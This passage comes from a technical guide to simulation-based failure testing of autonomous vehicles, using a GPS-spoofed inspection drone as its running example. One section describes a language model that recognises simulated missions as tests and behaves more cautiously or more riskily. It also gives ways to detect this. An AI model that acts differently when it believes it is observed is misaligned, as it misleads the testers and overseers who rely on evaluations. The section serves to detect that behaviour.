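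These tools use a surrogate model to avoid simulations rather than to guide a search. For example, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2021) uses learned models to identify safe scenarios so that testers can skip them.

Suppose the drone team skips every scenario with a predicted failure probability below 1%. If it skips 4,000 scenarios whose average probability is 0.5%, about 20 of them would have failed, even if the predictions are perfectly accurate. With an inaccurate surrogate, the team can miss far more failures. A surrogate fitted to passing runs at drifts of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 m/s would probably predict a pass at every drift, so the team would skip the whole failure band. The team would never correct the mistake, because skipped runs produce no data.

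The team can check for this by running a random sample of the skipped scenarios. But even if all 60 scenarios in a sample pass, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate, or about 200 of the 4,000. The check can catch a badly wrong surrogate, but it can't show that the skipped scenarios contain no failures.

People make similar predictions without a model when they assume that a system that passes a hard test will pass an easier one. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, call an autopilot "rational" if this assumption holds for it. They call it "determinate" if passing a manoeuvre from its start means it would also pass from any later point in the manoeuvre. Most of the eight open autopilots they tested did not have these properties. The example drone isn't rational either, since it passes at 1.0 m/s and fails at 0.6 m/s. A team should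 therefore be wary of skipping mild versions of an attack because the drone survived a strong one.

A surrogate fitted to old runs models the old software. After retraining the vision network, the drone team should therefore rerun a sample of tests across the whole range before using the old surrogate to decide which tests to skip.

### Searching a cheap simulator first

The team can also move runs to a faster simulator instead of skipping them. In multi-fidelity search, the team looks for failures in a fast, simplified simulator and confirms them in a slow, detailed one. Suppose the drone team's simple simulator takes one second per run because it adds errors directly to the position estimates. Its detailed simulator takes five minutes because it models the radio signals and renders the camera images. In ten hours, the team could complete 120 detailed runs. Alternatively, it could complete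 6,000 simple runs in 100 minutes and use the remaining time to rerun 100 of the failures and near-failures in the detailed simulator.

The two simulators can disagree in either direction, with very different consequences. If a scenario fails only in the simple simulator, the team wastes five minutes. If it would fail only in the detailed one, the team never runs it there and misses the failure. For example, the simple simulator draws no images, so a printed pattern on a pylon has no effect in it. The system passes every test that uses the pattern, and the search drops those tests.

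The team should therefore reserve some detailed runs for scenarios that passed in the simple simulator. Twenty runs would take 100 minutes. If 3% of the scenarios that passed would fail in the detailed simulator, the team has a 46% chance of seeing at least one failure in those twenty runs. It can improve its chances by choosing scenarios that involve things the simple simulator leaves out, such as images, radio reception or delays in the flight computer.

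A failure can also be lost when replayed unchanged in the detailed simulator, because small differences add up over a long run. A gust that arrives half a second later relative to the drone's movements may no longer push it across the limit. To compensate, the backward algorithm lets the search adjust the disturbances, starting near the end of the run.

Suppose the simple simulator finds that a steady drift of 0.5 m/s brings the drone to the 5 m limit after 20 seconds. The team starts the detailed simulator at second 17, with the drone 6.5 m from the line, so the search only has to find disturbances that move it another 1.5 m. Once the search succeeds, the team moves the start back to second 14, then to second 11, and so on until the search finds the failure when starting from the beginning. At each stage the search has only a few new steps to learn, so it needs fewer detailed runs than a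 search from scratch.

To do this, the team must be able to start the detailed simulator in the middle of a flight, which is hard with real hardware in the loop. The team must also restore the flight software's memory, not just the drone's position, because the alarm compares positions over time. An alarm that starts with an empty record at second 17 may behave differently from one that has recorded the drift for 17 seconds. If a failure appears when the simulation starts at second 17 but not when it starts from the beginning, it may be an effect of the restart. The method also needs a failure from the simple simulator, so it can't find failures that the simple simulator missed.

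### Spending runs where behaviour changes

Some tools search for the boundaries between passing and failing rather than for failures themselves. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, was designed for military test ranges, which can run only a few live tests. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) defines a performance boundary as a place where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in performance. According to *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, naval test facilities have used RAPT to find what triggers faults in the safety behaviour of uncrewed underwater vehicles.

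Like Bayesian optimisation, RAPT fits a surrogate to past runs, but it chooses scenarios where both the predicted slope of the score and the uncertainty are high. If it used only the slope, it would keep returning to edges it had already found, and if it used only the uncertainty, it would spread its runs evenly. Afterwards, a second program groups the runs that lie along the same edge so testers can pick a few from each group for live tests.

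Mullins and colleagues compared this search with Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads runs evenly across each parameter's range. On a two-parameter mathematical function with sharp edges, RAPT covered nearly all of the edges with fewer than half as many runs. Adding a third parameter greatly increased the number of runs it needed. They also applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to reach a goal and return before its battery ran out. The six parameters set the positions of three obstacles. They gave the vehicle a naive autopilot so that there would be edges to find, which makes it an easier test for RAPT than a well-designed system.

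The team can easily find an edge once it has a pass on one side and a failure on the other. The example drone passes at a drift of 0.2 m/s and fails at 0.4, so the team tries 0.3, then keeps testing the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. Five runs locate the lower edge to within 0.01 m/s. Six more locate the upper edge to the same precision, starting from a failure at 0.6 and a pass at 1.0. A grid with 0.01 m/s spacing from 0 to 5 m/s would take 501 runs.

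With more parameters, the edge becomes too large to map in this way. In the drone's four-parameter scenario of onset, drift, duration and wind, the edge is a three-dimensional surface, so ten points in each direction make 1,000 points to locate. The team then has to decide which parts of the edge matter, such as those at the wind speeds the drone meets most often.

Like other surrogate methods, boundary-seeking can miss a small failure region. One failure can also hide another. If the vision network misjudges the distance at drifts between 0.5 and 0.6 m/s, the spoofing already makes the drone fail at those drifts, so there is no boundary there to find. Boundaries also don't show how severe a failure is. The drone breaches its 5 m limit by 20 cm at 0.34 m/s and hits the line at 0.6 m/s, but a tool that uses only pass/fail results concentrates its runs near the boundaries at 0.33 and 0.8 m/s.

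### Old failures and new conditions after an update

The team must still decide how many of the 720 runs to use for known failures and how many for new conditions. If it only repeats known failures, it won't find new ones that retraining may have caused, and if it only explores new conditions, it may release software in which an old failure has returned. APFD doesn't help with this decision because it scores the order of a fixed set of tests and doesn't count failures outside that set.

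A simple rule is to use a third of the runs for known failure modes, divided equally among them, and the rest for new conditions. With 40 known modes, the drone team would run each one six times and have 480 runs left for exploring. The team should reuse the old random seeds for the known failures and choose new ones for exploring.

The rule works less well as the list grows. Suppose an old failure has returned but shows up in only 20% of runs because of random gusts. Six runs have a 74% chance of revealing it. With 80 modes, the team can run each only three times, and the chance falls to 49%. If the team insists on six runs per mode, 120 modes take all 720 runs and leave none for exploring.

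The rule also doesn't account for what the engineers changed. If they changed only the alarm's threshold, the team could give most of the repeat runs to spoofing and to failures that involve the camera, since the alarm determines when the drone relies on the camera. Choosing where to focus the repeat runs is harder after the engineers retrain a network, because nobody can tell from the new weights which situations it now handles differently.

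An adaptive rule gives more runs to the options that have produced the most failures, while still trying neglected ones occasionally. A drone test generator presented at ICST (2025) balances the two with an upper confidence bound, as in the tree-search formula, when deciding where to place obstacles in front of a simulated drone. This works well within one campaign, but failure counts from before an update come from different software. Tests for a repaired failure might find nothing for ten releases, so the rule would give them almost no runs, and the team could miss the failure if it returned in the eleventh.

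The team can guard against this by guaranteeing every known failure at least one run per release, and more if the failure is severe or intermittent. Known attacks deserve more guaranteed runs than their recent record alone would justify, because someone who already has the equipment can easily try an old attack on each new release.

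## Whether simulated failures occur in the real system

The drone team has so far found, counted and ranked failures only in simulation. The real drone may behave differently, and this sim-to-real gap can lead to false alarms, which are failures that happen only in the simulator, and missed failures, which happen to the real drone but can't happen in the simulator.

The slow-spoofing failure found in simulation would not occur on the real drone if the small jump at the start of a real attack always triggered the drone's alarm. The team would then have spent weeks repairing a weakness that nobody could exploit.

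A simulation can miss a real failure. Suppose the simulated alarm acts at once but the real one takes 3 seconds because the flight computer is busy. A drift of *d* m/s then moves the drone 3*d* metres before it switches to its camera, which is more than the 10 m margin when *d* exceeds 3.33. The real drone has a second failure band, from 3.33 m/s up to the transmitter's limit of 5 m/s. No search in simulation can find this band, because the simulated drone passes every run there.

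### How searches and opponents widen the gap

A search selects scenarios with low robustness values, whether those values come from the drone's behaviour or from simulator error. Suppose the drone is safe in all 1,000 scenarios a team tries, with a true robustness value of 2 m in each, and the simulator adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 m. About 23 runs will then show a failure. The lowest value will be around −1.2 m on average, so a search that reports its worst result will report a clear failure even though the drone is safe in every scenario.

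Real simulators' errors are usually concentrated where the model breaks down, which makes the team's work harder because a search can learn where that happens and keep going back. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) describe a possible example from their search for roads on which learned lane-keeping systems leave their lane. In the simulator BeamNG, the car often moved into the left lane after a sharp curve near the end of the road. They suspect the car was reacting to the end of the simulated road, and they didn't see the same behaviour in two other simulators.

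Failures that the simulator misses are more dangerous when there is an opponent, because the opponent can experiment on the real drone while the team tests a simulated one. Suppose a sound at a particular pitch disturbs the drone's motion sensors, and the simulator doesn't model sound. In ordinary use the drone may never encounter that pitch, so the omission hardly matters. But an opponent who buys the same drone and plays different sounds at it may quickly find the pitch, and can then use it in every attack.

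Researchers have little evidence yet on how well simulated attacks carry over to real systems. Sofia and colleagues write that the search-based testing they describe has so far been shown to work on ordinary faults and edge cases, and they list jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as next steps. The comparisons with real vehicles described here also involved no opponent, so they may overstate how reliable simulators would be under attack.

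### Simulated tests repeated on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated simulated tests with a real car. The driving software dates from January 2019, so the failure rates are out of date, but the study design is still a good model. They built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In the scenario, a self-driving car turns right while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. The search for failures varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. The car failed if its centre came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian's.

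About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs failed. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests to run on the track: two of these failures, three passes with failures nearby in the parameter space ("marginal"), and two passes surrounded by other passes ("robust"). They did 23 track runs in all, with a dummy as the pedestrian.

| Type of test | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance on the track | Track runs that failed |
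| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted failure | 1.9 to 2.2 m | 1.6 to 6.2 m | 5 of 8 |
| Marginal pass | 4.1 to 5.9 m | 1.9 to 14.4 m | 1 of 10 |
| Robust pass | 5.5 to 6.0 m | 2.8 to 9.0 m | 0 of 5 |

The predictions were clearly useful, since the tests predicted to fail did so in a far larger share of their runs than the others, and in one run the car hit the dummy. But the marginal test that failed on the track had a closest distance of 5.85 m in simulation, larger than that of one of the robust passes. A team that looked only at robustness values would have called this test safe, whereas the failures near it in the parameter space were a better warning.

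Too few robust passes were tested on the track to show how many real failures the simulator missed. About 26 simulated runs failed and about 1,268 passed. If five in eight of the simulated failures are real, the simulator found about 16 real failures, but it missed about 25 if 2% of the passes would have failed on the track. A 2% rate is consistent with the track tests, because five robust runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 45% on the failure rate.

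Even when a scenario fails both in simulation and on the track, the causes may differ. One scenario that was predicted to fail did so in two of its four track runs. Fremont and colleagues attributed the first failure, the collision, to the software not detecting the pedestrian for at least a second. They attributed the second to the planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path. These failures need different repairs, so the drone team should compare the logs of the simulated and real flights before it calls a failure confirmed.

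Part of the difference came from the track equipment. The crew had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so it didn't always set off at the planned moment. To remove these timing errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the dummy's actual timings. They compared the car's real and simulated paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst deviation between two timed paths. A path that is 1 m off at a single point, or 1 second late throughout, scores 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, so much of the gap remained. Fremont and colleagues concluded that the simulator was good enough to pick track tests, but not accurate enough to guarantee anything about the real car.

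### Where the differences come from

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems lists four problems that make a simulator hard to validate: missing features, inaccurate timing, sparse live data and randomness that the simulator leaves out.

A missing feature is something in the real environment that the simulator lacks, such as dust on the lens. According to the guidebook, missing features are particularly dangerous for learned models, which can be sensitive to details that people and conventional software ignore. The drone's vision network might rely on a faint texture that all the simulated power lines have but real ones lack.

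In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) studied whether such sensing errors matter more than errors in how the vehicle moves. They drove a small model car around indoor tracks with obstacles and repeated the same scenarios in four settings.

| Setting | What the software senses | What moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
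| Simulation | simulated camera and depth images | a simulated car |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | simulated images | the real car |
| Mixed reality | real images with simulated objects added | the real car |
| Real world | real images | the real car |

In the two middle settings, a motion-capture system tracked the real car and passed its position to the simulator, so the simulated view changed as the car moved. For mixed reality, a program drew the virtual obstacle over the real camera picture. In the depth image, it kept the closer of the real and virtual surfaces at each pixel.

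Errors in sensing changed the car's behaviour more than errors in movement did. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that pure simulation understated how much real runs vary, and that only mixed reality reproduced the failures seen in the real world. Errors in movement may matter much more for a drone in the wind than for a model car in a room. Mixed reality also still depends on how realistically the program draws the virtual obstacles. If the drone team used it to test a printed pattern on a pylon, the drone would see a real pylon, but the pattern, which is the part most in doubt, would still be simulated.

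Timing errors can produce failures like the one caused by the late alarm. In Fremont and colleagues' track tests, the driving software ran on a different computer from the one used in simulation, and they name this as a possible cause of the gap. The Department of Defense warns that testing anything other than the actual software on its intended operating system and processor risks missing important failure modes. Processor-in-the-loop testing could therefore reveal the drone's 3-second delay before any flight.

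Sparse live data is harder to fix. Suppose the team flies the real drone at drifts of 0.2, 1 and 2 m/s, and it passes each time, as the simulator predicted. These results can't distinguish the simulator from one whose alarm acts at 0.3 m/s, which would predict the same three passes but have no failure band for a 30-second attack. The guidebook says that some methods can validate a simulator when live tests cover only a small part of the simulated conditions. But they don't work across regions with no live data where behaviour may be highly nonlinear. Attacks often fall into such regions, and the guidebook gives complex threats as an example of what live data may leave out.

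Unmodelled randomness makes a single simulated result look more certain than it is. In one of Fremont and colleagues' marginal tests, the simulated car came no closer than 4.8 m to the pedestrian, while the closest distances in five real runs ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Repeated runs of the same simulation also differed, by about 1 to 4 on the Skorokhod scale. The simulator was deterministic, so this variation came from the driving software or its connection to the simulator, and fixing the simulator's random seed would not have removed it.

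Fremont and colleagues suggest using this variation to choose track tests, since a test that gives nearly the same result every time in simulation is more likely to give that result on the track. Large variation may also be worth reporting, because it can mean that the software is too sensitive to small changes. The drone team should therefore repeat each simulated failure several times before paying for a flight.

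### Using a second simulator as a check

Track tests are slow. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up their scenario, and then another half day for around 25 runs. Running the same scenario in a second simulator is a quicker check, since a failure caused by a quirk of one simulator is less likely to appear in the other.

Simulators often give different results for the same scenario. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a simplified and a detailed simulator. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, which plans a car's path. In its simplified simulator, Autoware Mini received the true positions of obstacles instead of detecting them from lidar data.

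Those percentages make the agreement sound better than it was, because the simulators mostly agreed on passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both, while at least 21.5% failed in one and passed in the other. So of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, no more than about 7% failed in both.

The consequences were worst in a scenario where a slower car cuts in front of the car under test. Six searches in the simplified simulator ran 3,675 tests and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Six searches of the same length in the detailed simulator ran 1,920 tests and found 772 failures, so the weakness was common but the simplified simulator couldn't reproduce it.

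The same study measured missed failures directly. During later searches that used both simulators, a learned classifier decided which scenarios could safely stay in the simplified one. The researchers took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simplified simulator and reran them in the detailed one. In an emergency-braking scenario, 20% of the sample failed, as did 16% for FrenetiX. The searches targeted dangerous situations, so the share would probably be lower among random scenarios. The detailed simulator may also be wrong, since the study used no real vehicle.

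A team can also use several simulators during the search itself. In their lane-keeping study, Sorokin and colleagues ran each road in two simulators, and the search favoured roads where the car strayed far from the centre of its lane in both, by similar amounts. Afterwards, they reran a selection of the failures five times each in a third simulator and counted a failure as confirmed only if the car failed all five times.

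On average, 70% of the failures from the ensemble search were confirmed, meaning that they recurred in simulators not used for the search. The figure was 65% for an older method, which searches in two simulators separately and compares the results afterwards, and 47% for searches in a single simulator. The comparison with single-simulator search somewhat favours the ensemble, because ensemble failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, whereas single-simulator failures had to recur in two. For one of the three lane-keeping systems, a search in one simulator found about as many confirmed failures as the best ensemble did in the same time, so a team could get a similar result for that system by searching in one simulator and filtering the failures afterwards.

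The benefit also depended on the pair of simulators used. BeamNG and Donkey gave confirmation rates of 99% and 98% for two of the systems but only about 25% for the third. For that system, BeamNG and Udacity reached 80%. A team can't know the best pair in advance, so a low confirmation rate may be due to a poor choice of simulators rather than a sound system.

Agreement among simulators is limited evidence because they can all omit the same conditions. All three simulators showed an asphalt road on green grass in sunny weather, so none could reveal a failure caused by rain. Requiring agreement also discards real failures that only one simulator can reproduce, such as printed-pattern attacks when the other simulator draws no images. An ensemble therefore reduces false alarms but risks missing more real failures.

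The rule that a failure must occur in five out of five runs has a similar drawback. A test that fails in 80% of runs has a 33% chance of meeting it, and one that fails half the time has a 3% chance. The two predicted failures on Fremont and colleagues' track occurred in two of four runs and three of four runs, so the rule would probably have discarded both. It suits researchers who want a clean comparison of search methods, but a team concerned about safety should record how often each failure recurs and keep the intermittent ones.

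Disagreements between simulators can still help a team choose its field tests. Sorokin and colleagues trained a model to predict where their simulators would disagree, and most of the roads it identified lay between the passing and failing regions. The drone team could fly some of the scenarios on which its simulators disagree, since a real flight can show which simulator is right.

Andrea Stocco of the Technical University of Munich co-authored the model-car experiment, both simulator comparisons and the white paper by Sofia and colleagues, so these recent studies are not independent of one another. The experiments used only cars, so a drone team has to find out for itself how large the gap between simulation and reality is in flight.

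### Choosing the field runs

A team that field-tests only the failures predicted in simulation can discover false alarms but not missed failures. Suppose a simulator predicts 20 failures, all of them real, and misses another 100. If the team flies only those 20 scenarios, it will confirm every prediction and conclude that the simulator is excellent. To find missed failures, the team has to fly scenarios that the simulator predicts are safe.

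According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommends exploring thousands of cases in simulation. It recommends then checking that the real system behaves as modelled in corner cases that span the range of performance. For the drone, this check could be a set of 30-second attacks past a dummy line in still air.

| Drift (m/s) | Simulator's prediction | What the opposite result would suggest |
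| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | failure (collision) | The slow-drift failure is a false alarm |
| 0.30 | pass, 6 m from the line | The failure band starts lower than predicted |
| 0.37 | failure, 3.9 m from the line | The failure band starts higher than predicted |
| 0.75 | failure (collision) | The alarm acts at slower drifts than predicted |
| 0.85 | pass, about 15 m from the line | The alarm needs a faster drift than predicted |
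| 2.0 | pass, about 15 m from the line | The simulator misses a failure |
| 4.5 | pass, about 15 m from the line | The simulator misses a failure |

Flights near the edges of the band measure where the edges are, but they are a poor test of the simulator as a whole because a tiny error can change the result. A flight at 0.6 or 4.5 m/s that contradicts the simulator is much more serious, because only a large error in the simulator could explain it.

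If the real alarm is 3 seconds late, only the flight at 4.5 m/s in the table has an unexpected verdict. The drone ends 1.5 m from the line, 13.5 m closer than in the simulation. The delay also affects the measured distance in slower flights that still pass. At 2 m/s, the drone ends 9 m from the line instead of 15 m. The team should therefore compare the whole recorded flight with the simulated one, because the verdicts can match even when the flights differ greatly in ways that would matter in other conditions.

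Each test needs several flights, because a failure that occurs half the time has a one in eight chance of not appearing in three flights. Three flights at each of the seven drifts make 21, which is close to the number of runs Fremont and colleagues' crew completed in half a day. If the drone survives all three flights at 0.6 m/s, the team should look for the reason before it removes the failure from its list. The range spoofer may have produced a larger jump than a skilled opponent's spoofer would.

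The table covers only one kind of attack. To look for missed failures elsewhere, the team can fly a random sample of all predicted passes. Ten flights have an 89% chance of including at least one failure if the simulator is wrong on 20% of its predicted passes, but only an 18% chance if it is wrong on 2%. The team should add flights in conditions it knows the simulator represents poorly, such as low sun or rain, and count them separately, because it can't use hand-picked flights to estimate how often the simulator is wrong.

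For many of these flights, the team can fly the real drone and have a program add the false drift to the receiver's output, as in the simulator, so nobody has to transmit a false signal. This tests the real alarm, flight computer, camera and motors in real wind, but not the receiver. The team has to test that separately, in a shielded room or at an event such as Jammertest.

### Systems that may recognise a test

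Another gap between simulation and reality can arise when a drone uses a language model to interpret its instructions and choose its next action, because the model may recognise a test and behave differently. Simulated missions can contain many clues, such as placeholder names, round coordinates, a radio channel with no other traffic, or an emergency that always begins a minute after take-off. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of tests, so a model could respond to these clues even if nobody intended it to.

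The simulator will miss failures if the model is more careful when a mission looks like a test, and it will produce false alarms if the model takes more risks because nothing seems to be at stake. More accurate physics wouldn't fix either problem. None of the driving systems in the track, model-car and simulator comparisons relied on a language model, so we can't use those results to estimate how large the effect might be.

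The team can check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test by running each scenario in two versions. One uses names, coordinates and radio traffic from real missions, and the other is labelled as a test. If the drone enters a forbidden area in 18 of 200 realistic runs but only 4 of 200 labelled ones, the team should stop relying on the labelled runs, because chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. If the two rates are the same, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests. The team can check this by giving the model an equal mix of logs from simulated and real missions and asking it which are which. If it is right 90% of the time, the simulated missions contain clues that the team needs to find and remove.

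## Organising the test campaign and using its results as evidence

After searching for failures, ranking them and flying the drone, the team knows how one version of its software fails. Repairing the software creates a new version, so the team has to repeat the work. Whoever approves the drone also needs records they can check.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop for the US Department of Defense, where most of its authors work. Before testing, the developers write down what they want to claim about the system, what evidence would support the claim and how reviewers will decide whether to accept it. They then test and improve the system until the reviewers accept the claim, and keep monitoring it in service. Setting the conditions first matters because a team that already knows its drone comes within 6 m of the line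 will be tempted to decide that 6 m is enough.

### The campaign as a loop

The framework doesn't prescribe who does each job. The drone team could divide the work like this.

| Step | Who does it | Record it leaves | Move on when | Repeat after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List threats | Safety and security analysts, with the drone's operators | Threats, assumed opponents and the range of each disturbance | Every threat is in the simulator or has a written reason for its absence | A newly published attack, a new sensor or a new place of use |
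| Search | Independent test team | Software and simulator versions, ranges, seeds and all runs, including passes | The search has found a planted failure and used its budget | Any change to the software or the simulator |
| Rank | Test team, with operators estimating costs | Failure modes with cause, severity, and frequency or feasibility | The team has reproduced each mode and traced its cause | A repair, or news that an attack has become easier |
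| Check on the real drone | Range crew | Flight logs beside the simulated runs | The team can explain every large difference | New hardware or a changed simulator |
| Repair | Developers | What changed and which failures it should stop | The developers' own tests pass | A failed re-test |
| Re-test | Independent test team | Old runs repeated, a new search, side effects | The old failure is gone and no worse one has appeared | Any later change to the same function |
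| Approve | A manager who answers for the damage | The decision, remaining failures, limits and an expiry date | The evidence meets the conditions set at the start | Expiry, an accident or a change of use |

The team uses the last column to decide how far back to go. A new camera gives opponents new ways to attack, so the team returns to the threat list. After a change to the alarm threshold, the team only has to repeat the search and the steps that follow it. Kapusta and colleagues also want reassessments at regular intervals, even if nobody has changed the system. That makes sense for the drone because opponents may have bought better transmitters in the meantime.

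The manager can approve a drone with known failures. The record should then state the limits that make those failures acceptable, such as a minimum distance from public roads, so that operators know what they must not do.

### The failure catalogue

The failure catalogue connects these steps. Each failure mode has one entry, which records its conditions, cause, rank, repair and re-test result. The Department of Defense recommends recording what caused each failure and how to reproduce it, then regularly reviewing past failures for patterns. For example, if five otherwise unrelated entries all involve the drone relying too heavily on its camera, the engineers should probably redesign that part of the software instead of patching it five times.

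Entries should stay in the catalogue after a repair, because a later update can bring the failure back. "Repaired" should always refer to a particular software version. The team should also keep the false alarms that field flights exposed, and record why each one was false, so that nobody investigates them again when the next search finds them. The catalogue contains working attacks with instructions, so only people who need it should have access.

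### Why the searchers should be independent

An engineer who set the alarm's threshold at 0.8 m/s probably believes that slower drifts are harmless and might leave them out of the search. The engineer also has a release date to meet. A poor choice of search settings can hide most failures, as the truck experiment showed, so someone who wants a clean result can easily weaken the search without lying, by no longer tuning the settings once a clean result appears.

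Outsiders, however, know less about the system and may waste runs on conditions that the developers could have quickly ruled out. The Department of Defense writes its guidance on autonomous systems mainly for independent government testers, yet it also recommends a single test team that works closely with software developers. In its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the department recommends involving testers from the start of development.

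These recommendations are compatible if independence limits the developers' control over test decisions but not the information they share. Developers can hand over logs, code and suspicions about where the system might fail, and they can add scenarios. They shouldn't be able to remove a scenario, change the pass mark or decide when the search stops.

Testers should also withhold some failures from the developers. If the developers retrain the vision network on 1,000 failed runs, the network may learn those particular scenes, and repeating them would show little about how it handles similar ones. The testers could hand over 700 runs and re-test with the other 300. A new search for failures is a stronger check, since the 300 may be near-copies of the 700.

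Independent teams can still miss a failure that none of them is assigned to look for. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks only for familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Neither examines whether a deceptive input could make the robot move dangerously, so both approve it. For the drone, one person should be responsible for a single catalogue that covers both safety and security.

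### One cycle for the drone

The analysts list an attack in which one person with one transmitter spoofs satellite signals for up to 60 seconds. The search finds the slow-drift failure, and range flights with a dummy line confirm it. The developers lower the alarm's threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 m/s and repeat the 30-second attacks. The drone now comes no closer than 6 m, which is a pass.

The test team then searches the full ranges again and finds that longer attacks still work. In a 60-second attack, every drift from 0.17 to 0.3 m/s brings the drone too close without triggering the alarm.

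The team also has to measure false alarms, because a more sensitive alarm will sometimes react when nobody is attacking. Suppose the satellite and camera positions normally diverge at a random speed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and the alarm checks once a second. The old threshold was eight standard deviations away, so fewer than one inspection in a trillion would have had a false alarm. The new one is three standard deviations away, and each check has a 0.27% chance of exceeding it. Over the 150 checks in an inspection, if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

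1 − 0.9973¹⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

A false alarm makes the drone reject a good satellite signal and rely on its camera. In the earlier example, low sun blinds that camera on one flight in 100. So on roughly one flight in 300, the drone would reject the satellite signal while its camera was blinded, about 100 times as often as a gust brings it too close. The repair could cause more damage than the attack, depending on what the drone does when it has no reliable position.

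If the team's 10,000 logged flights include both position estimates, it can estimate the real false-alarm rate by replaying them through the new alarm, without new flights. Each replay is valid up to that flight's first alarm, because until then the new software would have flown exactly as the old software did.

Averaging the divergence over ten seconds would reduce its standard deviation to about 0.03 m/s and almost eliminate these false alarms. But however fast the drift, the average would reach 0.3 m/s only after the spoofer had moved the drone 3 m. Averaging would still not address the slow 60-second attack, so the catalogue entry remains open.

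| Field | Entry for slow position drift (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Conditions | False drift of 0.33 to 0.8 m/s for 30 seconds, in still air |
| Cause | The alarm ignores divergence slower than its threshold |
| Rank | Severity 4, feasibility 2, for an opponent who has to invent the attack |
| Repair | Threshold lowered to 0.3 m/s in version 1.1 |
| Re-test | Passes 30-second attacks, with a closest approach of 6 m; fails 60-second attacks at 0.17 to 0.3 m/s |
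| Side effects | False alarms on about a third of inspections |
| Status | Open |

In the next cycle, the developers could add the alarm suggested earlier, which triggers when the two positions are 5 m apart. The team would then have to count false alarms again, because a camera estimate that is wrong by 5 m would also trigger it.

### Pointing an existing search at jamming

Teams may not need to build a new search tool for hostile conditions. In a white paper of August 2026, Sofia and colleagues at the German research institute fortiss propose keeping an existing search pipeline, such as OpenSBT, and changing only its objective. A search aimed at sensor denial would show how a perception model copes with poor or missing input. A search aimed at jamming and broken radio links would produce a catalogue of failures that engineers could use to decide which conditions to reproduce in a communications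 trial. The team has scheduled this work for 2026 and 2027, and wants to build a public robustness benchmark from the catalogue afterwards.

According to the white paper, nobody has yet validated the pipeline for these hostile conditions. Its account of the existing evidence is also inconsistent. One section describes tests of automatic emergency braking in cars, run in two driving simulators with the car-parts supplier DENSO, while another refers to the tested scenarios as ones for uncrewed aircraft. If only the car tests took place, a drone team would be applying the pipeline to a new type of vehicle as well as a new type of disturbance. Fortiss maintains OpenSBT and offers itself as a partner for such projects, so it stands to benefit if the idea is adopted.

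A new objective may not be enough, either. The white paper suggests using jamming or spoofing as the objective "instead of collision distance". Taken literally, that would lead the drone's search to the strongest spoofing, a drift of 5 m/s, which the alarm catches. The drone team should keep the distance to the line as the score and add the false drift to the disturbances that the search may vary. The team would then need to model the attack in the simulator, which is likely to take much more work than changing the score.

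The team could test the proposal with few resources by running OpenSBT on the drone with its old alarm and comparing how many runs OpenSBT and random sampling each need to find the failure. The test should vary the drift every second, because a constant drift is too easy to find.

### What the Pentagon's guidebooks advise

The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems covers adversarial testing, outlier search and failure-path testing as separate methods. Its recommendations are not binding.

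For adversarial testing, the guidebook recommends simulating realistic opponents, attacking by several routes, and repeating the tests as testers learn more about the system. Testers should check each layer of defence and work out what a successful attack would do to the mission. On the drone, this means testing the receiver's own checks with the alarm switched off, because a good alarm can hide the fact that the receiver accepts every false signal. The guidebook also warns that assumptions about the opponent may be wrong and that repeated hostile trials wear out equipment.

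It also recommends using red teams, groups who try to break the system, after the system enters service. Many serious failures are so rare that testers can't expect to see them all beforehand. But these exercises need permanent staff and money, may interrupt normal operations, and produce data that someone has to protect.

Outlier search looks for results that are far from the rest, for example more than three standard deviations from the mean. The Department of Defense recommends using it, together with a search for boundaries, to choose real-world tests. This works only if the simulator represents the system well enough.

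Outlier detection can also miss failures, as the drone example shows. Suppose the team runs 30-second attacks on the original software at evenly spaced drifts from 0 to 5 m/s. The robustness values have a mean of about 8.4 and a standard deviation of about 4.3. A run counts as an outlier if its value is below about −4.5, which happens at drifts from 0.48 to 0.8 m/s. The method misses the failures between 0.33 and 0.48 m/s, nearly a third of the failing range. If the team tests only 0 to 2 m/s, failures make up a larger share of the runs, the standard deviation rises to about 6, and no run counts as an outlier. Outliers are unusual results, so a system that fails often may have none. The team should first check every run against the 5 m requirement, then use outliers to look for strange behaviour among the passes.

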